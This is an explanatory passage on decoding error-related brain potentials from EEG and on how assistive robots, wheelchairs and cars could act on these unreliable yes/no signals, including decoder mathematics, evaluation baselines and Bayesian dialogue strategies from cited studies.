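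A shell game is closer to the driver's situation, because one person watches another choose. In an experiment by Stefan Kobza and Christian Bellebaum, the observers sometimes saw the ball being secretly switched, so they expected the player to pick the wrong shell. In those cases, the negative wave was larger when he picked the right shell than when he picked the wrong one. The wave therefore seems to depend more on surprise than on whether the choice is correct. However, a player who doesn't know about the switch and picks the right shell has made a mistake, given where he believed the ball was, and the observers might have been reacting to that.

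In *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) tried to separate the brain's response to unexpected choices from its response to wrong ones. They sped up the shells in half of the trials of a shell game, which made the player's choice harder to predict without changing which choice was right. Half of his choices were wrong. In 33 observers, a negative wave at about 160 milliseconds was larger for less expected choices. The researchers had predicted this effect for the wave at about 335 milliseconds, but that wave didn't vary with expectation. In the fast trials, it was larger for wrong choices. They hadn't predicted the early effect, so it needs repeating, but the result suggests that one stretch of EEG can contain responses to both unexpected and wrong choices at different moments.

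Results from studies of feedback are just as mixed. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the negative wave was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and larger after unexpected than expected feedback. *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* found larger waves after any unexpected judgement from other people, with no specific difference between judgements better and worse than expected. In *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates*, responses to wins and losses differed clearly when people had positive expectations, but not significantly when their expectations were negative.

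On balance, the error potential shows that something went against what the person expected or hoped for, and it is usually strongest when the event went against both. It does not directly measure the person's opinion. In most laboratory tasks this distinction hardly matters, because the participant knows the target, the machine is usually right, and every surprise is a mistake. On a real road, surprises and mistakes often do not coincide.

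### When the response doesn't match the person's opinion

Suppose a car suggests a detour around a closed road. The driver hasn't heard about the closure, so the arrow surprises her. A second later she sees the sign and is glad of the suggestion, but the decoder may already have detected an error potential and cancelled the turn. Something similar could happen whenever a machine finds a better solution than its user had in mind.

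Error potentials shrink as mistakes become common. If a car has proposed the same wrong turn on each of the last ten mornings, its driver may disagree as much as ever, but her brain may hardly react. This is a problem for a machine that learns, because it makes the most mistakes at the start. A robot that treats a weaker response as a better score could count a mistake as approved when its user has only come to expect it.

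She also won't react if she misses the arrow, or if she sees it but doesn't realize it is wrong. Accuracy figures from laboratories mostly don't reflect this problem, because the participants' only job is to watch.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters. Take a decoder as good as Ferrez and Millán's, which labels 80 percent of wrong actions and 18 percent of right ones as errors. If the driver notices every wrong arrow, the label "no error" follows 82 percent of right arrows and 20 percent of wrong ones, so it is about four times as likely after a right arrow. Now suppose that she notices only 60 percent of the wrong arrows, and that her brain responds to the others as it does to right ones. "No error" then follows

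0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 82% ≈ 45%

of wrong arrows, and is less than twice as likely after a right one. The label "error" holds up better. It is still about three times as likely after a wrong arrow as after a right one. The absence of an error potential is therefore weak evidence that the driver agrees, and it becomes weaker the less closely she is watching.

Finally, the driver can be wrong. If she has confused this junction with the next one, a correct arrow will evoke an error potential, and a perfect decoder will detect it. Better electrodes and more training data can't correct this, because the decoding is already accurate. The car would need another source of information, such as its map, to determine that it should ask her again before dropping the turn.

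## How is one brain response turned into a yes or a no?

Software labels a driver's reaction to an arrow as a yes or a no by comparing about half a second of EEG with EEG from earlier reactions to arrows known to be correct or incorrect. It first has to find that half second in the recording and remove as much noise as it can.

### From a recording to a list of numbers

The computer first marks the moment when the machine reveals its choice. This is easy for an arrow on a screen but harder for a robot, because motors respond late. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their own hand. In 30 percent of trials, the arm stopped responding and lifted by 5 cm. It began to lift about 0.21 seconds after the computer triggered the error, so the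 researchers timed the brain response from the start of the lift. If they had timed it from the trigger, a peak 0.35 seconds after the lift began would have appeared at 0.56 seconds.

The software then filters the recording. The error potential consists of slow waves, so many pipelines keep only frequencies between about 1 and 10 cycles per second. This removes slow drift, interference from power lines and much of the electrical activity of muscles. A live system needs a causal filter, which uses only samples that have already arrived. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, point out that many published tests also used later samples, so a live system couldn't reproduce their accuracy.

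The software cuts a window out of the filtered recording, often from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. Ending the window later would include more of the response but delay the answer. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the window to end, since the decoders that Wyman and Hirshfield timed on an ordinary computer processor typically needed less than 3 milliseconds per response.

Even a short window contains a lot of data, so researchers reduce it to a smaller set of numbers, called features. Lopes-Dias and colleagues recorded from 61 electrodes 500 times a second, so their window of 0.45 seconds held more than 13,000 voltages. Most of these were redundant, because neighbouring electrodes and neighbouring moments have similar voltages. The team used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller number of weighted sums, and kept about 140 sums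 that accounted for 99 percent of the variation. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (2025) used a simpler method, reducing the recording to 60 samples a second and averaging neighbouring samples.

### Linear discriminant analysis

The classic decoder for error potentials is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Write the features of one reaction as a list x. From the calibration recordings, the software calculates the average list after wrong actions, μ_E, and after right actions, μ_C. It also calculates a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies from trial to trial and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The score of a new reaction is

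y = wᵀx + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ_E − μ_C)

and b = −½ wᵀ(μ_E + μ_C) + ln(π_E / π_C)

The term wᵀx is the weighted sum. The constant b places the boundary halfway between the two averages and then shifts it according to how common wrong actions (π_E) and right actions (π_C) are. A positive score y means "error", and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) converts the score into the probability of an error.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ lets the decoder cancel noise that electrodes share. Suppose electrode A picks up an error response of 4 microvolts, along with noise that is typically 10 microvolts. Electrode B picks up no response, but its noise is equally large and has a correlation of 0.8 with A's. LDA gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −0.8, up to a common factor. Subtracting 0.8 times B from A leaves the response at 4 microvolts and reduces the noise from 10 to 6.

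The weights are only as good as the estimate of Σ. With 140 features, the matrix has 9,870 different entries, and Lopes-Dias and colleagues had to estimate them from 240 calibration trials, 72 of them with errors. Many of the correlations in such an estimate are accidents of the sample. Shrinkage LDA therefore replaces Σ with

(1 − λ)Σ + λνI

where ν is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger λ pulls the estimated correlations closer to zero.

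### Measuring a decoder

A decoder can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two scores. Sensitivity is the share of wrong actions that it labels "error", and specificity is the share of right actions that it labels "no error". Raising the probability required for an "error" label increases specificity and reduces sensitivity.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tried 41 thresholds on each person's calibration data and kept the one with the highest product of sensitivity and specificity. In the live test, the decoder caught 70 percent of the errors and raised no alarm in 86.8 percent of the error-free trials. The task was harder than judging an arrow because the arm could fail at any moment. The decoder therefore examined a new window every 18 milliseconds and raised an alarm when two in a row passed the threshold. Error-free trials lasted about two seconds, so at the same rate a minute of faultless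 movement would produce about four false alarms. An alarm at any time after the error counted as a success, so some of the 70 percent may be due to chance.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures a decoder's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of right actions wrongly labelled "error" at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good labels, because the threshold may be in the wrong place. Wyman and Hirshfield used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and all five of their decoders did worse at labelling actions than their AUCs suggested they could.

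Many studies also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A decoder that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on this measure. With fewer trials, a decoder must score further above 50 percent to show that it does better than chance, since random guessing gets more than 58 out of 100 trials right about one time in 20. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017) puts the chance level at about 58 percent with a simulated robot and 60 percent with a real one. Its decoders averaged 91 percent with the simulated robot and 90 percent with the real one, though individual participants ranged from 73 to 98 percent with the real robot.

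The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed turn is wrong, D the cost of dropping a good turn and K the cost of keeping a bad one. Dropping the turn is worthwhile if pK is greater than (1 − p)D, which means that

p > D / (D + K)

If a bad turn delays the driver by eight minutes and dropping a good one delays them by two, the car should drop the turn whenever the probability that it is bad exceeds 20 percent. If the delays are reversed, the threshold is 80 percent. Fava, Villani and Sabattini argue in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals* (2025) that for robots a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm, which may only cause an unnecessary correction. That is reasonable for a robot that can pause and restart, but less so for a car that brakes in traffic.

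### Spatial filters, covariance features and neural networks

A spatial filter is a weighted sum of the electrodes, like the subtraction of B from A above, applied at every moment to produce one cleaner channel. A widely used method called xDAWN chooses the weights u that maximise

uᵀSu / uᵀTu

where S is the covariance between electrodes of the average response to the event, and T is the covariance of the whole recording. The resulting channel owes as much of its power as possible to the response. Software usually keeps a few such channels.

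Covariance features use these channels to compare shapes. The software combines the new reaction with the average responses from calibration and calculates how closely each pair of curves rises and falls together. The results form a covariance matrix, and a reaction that resembles the average error response produces large entries in the part that compares the two. Covariance matrices form a curved space, where ordinary averages and distances can be misleading. Riemannian methods therefore project the matrices onto a flat space that touches the curved one near their average, where a linear classifier such as LDA can separate the two classes.

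Neural networks learn these steps from the data. The most common one, EEGNet, first learns filters that act on the signal over time, then a set of electrode weights for each filter. Further layers condense the result into a probability. Wyman and Hirshfield's version for three electrodes has only 2,017 adjustable parameters. They also tested EEG-Deformer, which has about 560,000 parameters and combines this kind of network with a transformer, the design behind large language models. It did no better than EEGNet on error potentials.

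*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) compared decoders on 16 people. Each watched a simulated robot arm make 500 movements, a fifth of them in the wrong direction. EEGNet reached an AUC of 0.91 for the nine people who wore 64 electrodes with conductive gel, and did just as well with 16 of those electrodes. With all 64 electrodes, the covariance method reached 0.88 and LDA 0.75. But LDA received only summary features, such as each electrode's average voltage and peak-to-peak range, which discard most of the information about when the peaks occur, so the comparison understates what LDA can do with the usual voltage samples. In 2014, *Errare machinale est* concluded that the classifiers in the literature performed about equally well.

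The other seven participants wore dry electrodes, which are quicker to put on, and EEGNet's AUC for this group was 0.84. Different people wore each type of electrode, so some of the gap in AUC may come from the participants.

### Calibration and new users

A decoder needs example reactions to actions labeled right or wrong, which usually come from a calibration session with the person who will use it. Researchers then have to test it on reactions it was not fitted to. In the study by Vukelić and colleagues, another standard classifier, the support vector machine, had an AUC of 0.91 on its training data from dry electrodes but only 0.68 on new reactions from the same people, because it had mostly fitted noise.

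Calibration often takes about half an hour, but *Errare machinale est* cites two studies in which decoders still worked as well several months later. Changing the task is more of a problem because it shifts the timing of the peaks. A decoder fitted to cursor movements may need adjusting before it can read reactions to a robot.

To find out whether a new user can skip calibration, researchers train a decoder on everyone except one person, test it on that person and repeat this for each participant. Wyman and Hirshfield did this with two public sets of recordings, using only three electrodes along the midline of the head and a causal filter. The table shows their AUCs next to those of the calibrated decoders:

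| Decoder | Calibrated, gel (9 people) | Calibrated, dry (7 people) | New users, first set (11 people) | New users, second set (6 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, summary features | 0.75 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| xDAWN and covariance | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| EEGNet | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The table shows that a decoder trained on other people can work well above chance with very little equipment. It can't show how much accuracy a user loses by skipping calibration, because the tasks and equipment differed. Wyman and Hirshfield's own decoder, which matches each peak in a reaction to the peaks of an average error response, reached a balanced accuracy of 76.6 percent on the first set. Schonleitner, Otter and colleagues had reported 72.7 percent on the same recordings with 27 electrodes in their 2020 paper, *Calibration-Free Error-Related Potential Decoding with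 Adaptive Subject-Independent Models*.

Results varied widely between people. EEGNet's AUC on the first set had a standard deviation of 0.10 across participants. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained EEGNet in the same way on recordings of 12 people watching a robot. EEGNet's accuracy was between 70 and 90 percent for most of them but barely above chance for some.

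Both of these studies used existing recordings, and there have been fewer live tests. *Feel Your Reach* (2022) tested eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight people without them as they controlled a robot arm, using a decoder trained entirely on other people's data. The decoder worked better than chance for participants in either group whose error potential had a clear shape. The injured group's responses were weaker on average and varied more from person to person, so the people most likely to need such a system may benefit least from a decoder trained on others. Iwane et al. (2024) recorded 37 people whose virtual bodies did not quite follow their reaching movements, and also found that a decoder could generalise to new users.

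A compromise is to start with a general decoder and adjust it with a short calibration. In *Explicit modelling of subject dependency in BCI decoding*, Romani, Paissan and colleagues (2025) gave small neural networks information about whose EEG they were processing, then adapted the networks to new people with little data. They tested the method on event-related potentials in general rather than on error potentials.

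### Eye and muscle movement

A decoder will use anything that differs between right and wrong actions, including eye movements. Each eyeball is electrically positive at the front and negative at the back, so a glance to one side changes the voltage across the scalp, often by more than an error potential does. Blinks have an even larger effect. If a driver looks back at the road sign whenever an arrow surprises her, a decoder might seem to detect her judgement when it is detecting only the glance.

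Researchers try to prevent eye movements and blinks, and to remove the traces of any that still happen. Lopes-Dias and colleagues told participants to keep their eyes on the target. They also placed three electrodes around the eyes and recorded deliberate eye movements and blinks before the experiment, so that software could use these recordings to subtract eye activity from the EEG. Other researchers use independent component analysis, which splits the EEG into statistically independent parts, and discard the parts that look like blinks. Researchers can also check whether eye activity reveals the answer by training the same decoder on the eye electrodes alone and seeing whether it can still tell right actions from wrong ones.

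The usual filter removes much of the muscle activity, which is mostly faster than 10 cycles per second, but not the slow brain waves that accompany preparing or making a movement. If an experiment had people press a button only after errors, a decoder could learn to detect the button press. Similarly, during calibration in the robot arm experiment, participants kept moving their hand in trials without an error but had to hold still after the arm stopped, so the decoder may have learned the difference between moving and stopping as well as the response to the error.

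Wyman and Hirshfield tested what their decoder relied on by turning the average error response upside down after training. On the first set of recordings, the AUC of the decoder's shape-comparison part fell from 0.81 to 0.19, so its decisions depended on the shape of the response. This makes it less likely that the decoder relied on an irrelevant cue but can't rule it out, because an eye movement that regularly follows errors would also become part of the average shape.

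### How often is a detected error real?

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the decoder labels actions already known to be right or wrong. The car has to reason the other way, from the label to the action, and the answer depends on how often the car is wrong in the first place. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | "error") = sensitivity × e / [sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)]

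Take a decoder with a sensitivity of 73.5 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, and let the car make 1,000 proposals:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals detected | Right proposals labelled "error" | Chance that a detected error is real | Accuracy of the decoder | Accuracy of always assuming agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 221 of 300 | 56 of 700 | 80% | 86% | 70% |
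| 5% | 37 of 50 | 76 of 950 | 33% | 91% | 95% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 79 of 990 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

The decoder is the same in every row, but when the car is nearly always right, most detections are false alarms because there are so many right proposals to mislabel. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the decoder caught every wrong proposal, only 11 percent of detections in the last row would be real. Specificity would have to rise from 92 to 99.8 percent to bring that figure to 80 percent with the original sensitivity.

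Laboratory experiments mostly resemble the first row of the table. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35 percent of trials. Few people would buy a car that suggested the wrong turn that often. Rarer mistakes evoke stronger error potentials, which should raise sensitivity in everyday use, but the table shows that this would help only a little.

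The last column is the baseline for any claim about accuracy. It gives the accuracy of a system with no electrodes that always assumes agreement, and so is right whenever the machine is right. When 5 percent of proposals are wrong, this system is 95 percent accurate and the decoder is 91 percent accurate, although the system never catches a mistake. The decoder may still be worth having if a missed mistake is harmful enough, but its accuracy alone isn't enough to judge that.

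The results of Fava and colleagues show why the baseline matters. They trained decoders on one public set of recordings and tested them on another, which was a hard test because both the people and the task were new. One of their best decoders had an accuracy of 79.6 percent, a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 99.8 percent, and an F1 score of 88.6 percent. The F1 score combines recall with the share of detections that are real. These three figures imply that about 79 percent of the test reactions belonged to the class that the decoder was supposed to detect. Errors were the minority in these recordings, so the recall figure appears to describe right actions rather than errors. Always answering "no error" would have given almost the same accuracy, recall and F1 score (79, 100 and 88 percent). The result is therefore little evidence that the decoder could recognise errors in a new experiment.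 When the training data included other people from both experiments, the best accuracy was 89.4 percent, clearly above the baseline.

A weaker decoder can be right less often than the assumption that the driver always agrees, even when the car's mistakes are common. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 68 percent and the car is right 70 percent of the time. The decoder's labels are then right 68 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the assumption. After one detected error, the chance that the turn is wrong rises from 30 percent to about 48 percent. If wrongly reversing a turn is as bad as wrongly keeping it, the car should not reverse its decision on that evidence alone, because the turn is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But the increase is large enough to justify asking the driver again or looking for other evidence before turning.

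## How can a machine act on answers that are often misread?

The simplest rule is to cancel an action when the decoder detects an error potential and to go ahead otherwise. Under this rule, every misreading causes a wrong action.

A robotic wheelchair might reach a crossing where the user could want to go left, forward or right. It proposes these directions in random order, starting again if the decoder rejects all three, and takes the first one that the decoder labels "no error". If the decoder correctly labels 92 percent of the wanted directions and 73.5 percent of the unwanted ones, the wheelchair will go where the user wants about 73 percent of the time. It will get through six such crossings without a wrong turn only 15 percent of the time.

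A robot can do better by treating each label as evidence and acting only when enough of it favours one action. BrainChooser did this with commands, and the same idea works for judgements.

### Proposing and asking again

*Brain-coupled interaction for semi-autonomous navigation of an assistive robot* (Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that drives by itself and stops wherever the user might have a preference. It then proposes an action, receives a yes or a no, and keeps proposing until the answers clearly favor one action. The work was aimed at wheelchairs but used a small wheeled robot.

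To find these places, the robot scans the half-circle in front of it with a laser. The software divides the scan into nine sectors and takes the largest distance in each, which shows where the openings are. It compares these distances, F₁ to F₉, with about 700 simulated scans of each of eight kinds of place: a corridor, a dead end, two bends, three T-junctions and a four-way crossing. The probability of each kind of place T is

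P(T | F₁…F₉) ∝ P(T) × P(F₁ | T) × … × P(F₉ | T)

where ∝ means that the software then scales the results so that they add up to 1. P(T) is the same for every kind of place. In simulated tests, the software recognised each kind at least 94.5 percent of the time. It starts a dialogue with the user when it detects a new kind of place whose probability exceeds the next highest by more than 0.5.

The software then assigns a probability to each of five actions: right, forward, left, U-turn and stop. The researchers wrote a table of these probabilities for each kind of place. At a bend to the left, for example, "left" gets 0.80. The software averages over the kinds of place the scan might show:

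P(a) = Σ P(a | T) × P(T | F₁…F₉)

When a scan could show either a bend or a T-junction, the machine keeps the options for both. If an obstacle is too close, it can only stop or make a U-turn.

The robot proposes the likeliest action, which users preferred to the other strategies that the team tried. After each answer, the software updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the update is

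new P(a) ∝ P(label | the user wants a) × old P(a)

The first factor comes from the decoder's error rates. Perrin and colleagues took these from *To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007), in which volunteers watched a cursor move towards or away from a target. For one volunteer, the decoder recognised 92 percent of the correct moves and 73.5 percent of the errors. (The 2010 paper's text calls the 92 percent the "true positive" rate, which would normally refer to errors, but its table of error rates matches the original study.) If the user wants the proposed action, the label is therefore "no error" with probability 0.92 and "error" with probability 0.08. If the user wants anything else, these probabilities are 0.265 and 0.735.

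At a four-way crossing, the software starts with 0.28 each for right, forward and left, 0.12 for a U-turn and 0.04 for stopping. Suppose that the robot proposes "right" and the decoder detects an error. The software multiplies the probability of "right" by 0.08, which gives 0.022, and the other four by 0.735, which gives 0.206, 0.206, 0.088 and 0.029. These add up to 0.552, and dividing each by this total gives the second row of the table. Forward and left are now tied, so suppose that the robot proposes "left" next and the decoder twice finds no error:

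| | Right | Forward | Left | U-turn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| "Error" after "right" | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| "No error" after "left" | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "No error" after "left" again | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

An "error" label is stronger evidence than a "no error" label. "Error" is about nine times as likely when the proposal is wrong as when it is right (0.735 / 0.08), while "no error" is about 3.5 times as likely when the proposal is right as when it is wrong (0.92 / 0.265). The robot therefore needs more "no error" labels to accept an action than "error" labels to drop one.

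"Right" also keeps a small probability after the user has apparently rejected it. If the decoder misread that answer, later answers can raise the probability again. The simple rule can't correct such a mistake because it treats each label as final.

These error rates are optimistic because they come from the best of the three volunteers. For the weakest, the decoder recognised 83.8 percent of the correct moves and 58.9 percent of the errors. With that decoder, the probability of "left" would reach only 0.69 after the same sequence of labels, and would need two more "no error" labels to exceed 0.88.

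### When to stop asking

The robot acts once the probability of the most likely action exceeds that of the next by a set margin. In the example, "left" leads by 0.48 after the first "no error" and by 0.80 after the second, so with a margin of 0.5 the robot would act only after the second. Perrin and colleagues do not give the margin they used. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026), a paper on assistive arms that users command with brain, muscle and eye signals, criticises the field for setting the trigger for action by experiment instead of treating it as a decision problem.

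The robot can decide whether to ask again by comparing the time another question takes with the time it is likely to save. Suppose that a wrong turn wastes a minute and a question takes three seconds. After the first "no error", the robot would be right 67 percent of the time if it turned left immediately, and 76 percent of the time if it asked once more and then took the most likely action. That gain of nearly nine percentage points saves about five seconds on average, so the question is worth asking. After the second "no error", "left" would still be the most likely action even if the decoder then detected an error. One more answer couldn't change the choice, so a robot that looks only one question ahead should turn left.

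The effect of an answer also depends on how sure the software already is. Perrin's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Semi-Autonomous Navigation of an Assistive Robot Using Low Throughput Interfaces*, describes a version that learns its user's habits, including how they depend on the time of day or on events such as a phone ringing. The robot can then propose the usual direction first, or even a destination, so it needs fewer answers. With the error rates above, once the software gives an action a probability of more than 90 percent, a single detected error still leaves that action more likely right than wrong. This protects the user from false alarms on routine trips, but she may have to disagree twice when she wants to go somewhere else.

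### Testing the dialogue

Perrin and colleagues tested the dialogue in a simulated building. A simulated user knew the way to a goal room, and the researchers set how often the interface misread the answers. The shortest route took six decisions, and a run failed if the robot needed 30 or more. They ran each of nine conditions 50 times:

| Condition | Error rates the software assumed | "Yes" read correctly | "No" read correctly | Goal reached |
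|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No user | none | no answers | no answers | 18% |
| 2. Perfect interface | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Perfect interface, two passages blocked | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. EEG interface | none | 92% | 73.5% | 100% |
| 5. 75-percent interface | none | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| 6. Random interface | none | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 7. EEG interface | 8% and 26.5% | 92% | 73.5% | 100% |
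| 8. Worse than assumed | 8% and 26.5% | 85% | 65% | 100% |
| 9. Better at "no" than "yes" | 8% and 26.5% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

Without a user, the robot wandered, because it had no information about the goal. With random answers, it often chose opposite actions in succession, such as forward and then a U-turn. The random answers didn't improve the results, though with so few runs the difference between 18 and 10 percent could be due to chance.

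Condition 4 is the most informative. Its software assumes a perfect interface and accepts the first "no error" as final, just as the simple rule does, yet the robot still reached the goal every time. It succeeded because it had many more decisions than it needed and could recover from a wrong turn. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the robot interpreted its user's signals at each crossing.

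When the software used a Bayesian update to account for the error rates, the robot kept close to the shortest path in nearly every run, while in condition 4 it made more detours. The update also led the robot to ask more questions, occasionally more than ten in a row. A wheelchair can wait at a crossing while its user answers them, but a car approaching a junction at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, which leaves time for one or two.

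Conditions 8 and 9 show that the assumed error rates need not be exact. The robot chose more wrong actions in condition 8 than in condition 7, but fewer than in condition 5.

Brain signals did not steer the robot in any of these experiments. The team drove the real robot around an office three times to test how well it recognised places. It stopped for 22 to 30 decisions per trip, partly because every open office door counted as a junction. In separate sessions, the researchers recorded people's EEG while they watched video from the robot's camera, with its proposals overlaid as icons. A program answered the proposals for them and was wrong 20 percent of the time. The averaged recordings showed much the same peaks as reactions to a simple cursor. This suggests that people also produce error potentials in a realistic setting, but the researchers did not decode individual reactions during the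 drive.

The choice of icons came from an earlier experiment. Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparative Psychophysical and EEG Study of Different Feedback Modalities for HRI*, had 22 people watch a simulated robot in a maze and press a key when it proposed a wrong turn. They reacted fastest to arrow icons, coloured squares and vibrations on the upper back. They made the fewest mistakes with spoken words, closely followed by icons, and the most with tones played to the left, right or centre. An icon also gives the decoder a clearer starting time than a spoken "left", which takes a moment to recognise.

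### Finding a hidden target

The robot at the crossing needs a separate answer for each decision. If the user has a fixed destination, a machine can infer it by combining the user's reactions from the whole journey.

Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, in *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task*, tested this on a five-by-five grid. A cursor moved one square at a time, or drew circles around itself to propose its current square as the target. Four people silently judged each action. They had first watched about 400 actions, a fifth of them wrong, to calibrate the decoder.

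Before the experiment, the software worked out the best route to each of the 25 squares. From these routes it calculated q_i, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when an action makes sense for someone heading to square i. The decoder estimated the probability c that the user approved of the action, and the software updated every possible target:

new p_i ∝ [c × q_i + (1 − c) × (1 − q_i)] × old p_i

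The first term grows with the user's apparent approval and favours targets for which the action makes sense. The second grows with apparent disapproval and favours the other targets. Suppose the cursor moves right and c is 0.8. A target directly to the right, with a q of 0.9, gets a factor of 0.74, while a target to the left, with a q of 0.05, gets 0.23. This one reaction roughly triples the likelihood of the target on the right relative to the one on the left, and it also updates the other 23 squares.

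The cursor stopped when one square reached a 0.9 probability of being the target. It found all 40 targets, although the decoder was right only about three quarters of the time. Participants chose half of the targets themselves, and these were not shown on the screen. A run took an average of 23 actions, roughly three seconds apart, so it lasted a little over a minute.

Iturrate and colleagues compare this with about 150 actions for a cursor that moves at random, which is easy to beat. A more demanding comparison is a cursor that starts in a corner, goes through the squares row by row and proposes each one as the target. With a perfect decoder, it would need 25 actions on average. If the decoder missed a quarter of the errors, this cursor would usually stop at a wrong square within a few proposals. Combining the reactions therefore made an unreliable decoder about as useful for this task as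 a perfect one would be for the row-by-row search.

The method also uses the decoder's confidence, which Perrin's update ignores. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that most systems waste this information by reducing each reaction to a yes or a no. At the crossing, for example, the decoder might give "right" a 55 or a 95 percent chance of being an error. If the decoder treats errors and correct actions as equally common and these figures are accurate, the probability of "right" should fall from 0.28 to 0.24 in the first case and to 0.02 in the second. With a fixed error rate, it falls to 0.04 in both cases.

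Error signals are harder to decode with a real robot, because it moves continuously and the decoder has no exact moment to examine. *Shared control of a robot using EEG-based feedback signals* (2013) reports a preliminary test with a mobile robot and, according to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, one participant. When the decoder detected an error, the robot paused for a second and the software picked a new target, treating places the robot had been facing or turning towards as less likely. The robot reached the chosen goals in 60 and 121 seconds and could recover from false alarms, but two runs by one person show only that the method can work.

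*Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification* (Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh, 2023) compared accumulating evidence over several readings with trusting each one. The researchers used EEG from eight people who had watched a cursor on a line of nine squares. A decoder sorted reactions to the cursor's movements into four kinds: moving closer to the target, reaching it, moving away from it and stepping off it. The decoder also judged whether the cursor had identified the right square. The researchers then simulated a robot that, after each action, received a randomly chosen recording of a reaction to that kind of action.

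On the line, a robot that treated every reading as correct found the target in 54.9 percent of runs. On a grid of 400 squares, this fell to 6.4 percent, because a longer search gives the decoder more chances to falsely detect an arrival. With the Bayesian method, the robot found between 62 and 98 percent of the targets on the large grid, depending on how much evidence it required before it stopped. Requiring more evidence also slowed the search, raising its length, adjusted for the distance to the target, from 7.8 to 12.6. Using four kinds of reaction instead of two mostly made the search faster, with little effect on accuracy.

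The study simulated the robot's search of 400 squares, and nobody watched it. The simulation assumes that people would react to the robot's hundredth step as they did to its first few steps on a short line.

### Learning how far to trust the signal

In the systems above, researchers wrote the rule for combining reactions. *Error-related potential-based shared autonomy via deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wang, Chen and Lin, 2022) instead uses a neural network that learns one. A simulated robot searched for a target on a map of 11 by 11 squares but could detect it only from the same square or a neighbouring one. The user saw the whole map. After each step, the robot received a 1 if the decoder detected an error and a 0 otherwise.

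The researchers treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which a machine can't observe its full situation and has to act on a history of incomplete or unreliable observations. They used the decoded brain signal as one more unreliable sensor and fed it into a recurrent neural network, along with what the robot could detect, its last action, the number of steps so far and the squares it had visited. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can combine several of the user's reactions before the robot changes course.

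Training takes far more steps than a person could watch, so the researchers simulated the user. The simulated signal was 1 when a step lengthened the shortest route to the target and 0 otherwise. The researchers then flipped the signal at a set rate. The robot received a reward of 20 for reaching the target and lost 0.01 per step.

The network learned to use the signal according to its reliability. When it had trained on a signal that was at least 80 percent accurate, the robot changed direction as soon as it received an error signal. At lower accuracies, it waited for more evidence. With a signal that was 70 percent accurate, a network that had trained on perfect signals needed about 40 steps to find the target, while one that had trained at 75 percent accuracy needed about 27. With perfect signals, the first network needed about 10 steps and the second about 12. Training a machine on a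 signal that contains errors therefore saves many more steps when the signal is unreliable than it adds when the signal is perfect.

In simulation, a signal with 70 percent accuracy made the robot 14.1 percent faster than the same kind without feedback. This comparison leaves out runs that took more than 60 steps. With those runs included, feedback cut the average on the map without obstacles from 51.2 steps to 34.8, or 32 percent, because it also prevented many of the longest searches. Below 70 percent accuracy, feedback made no clear difference.

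That 70 percent threshold in calibration excluded seven of the 16 real users, and flat batteries ended the experiment for two others. The remaining seven guided the robot live, with an average accuracy of 73 percent on the open map and 69 percent on a map with obstacles. The robot was 14.9 percent faster with their feedback than without it, according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results give 12.4 percent for the open map and 8.4 percent for the one with obstacles.

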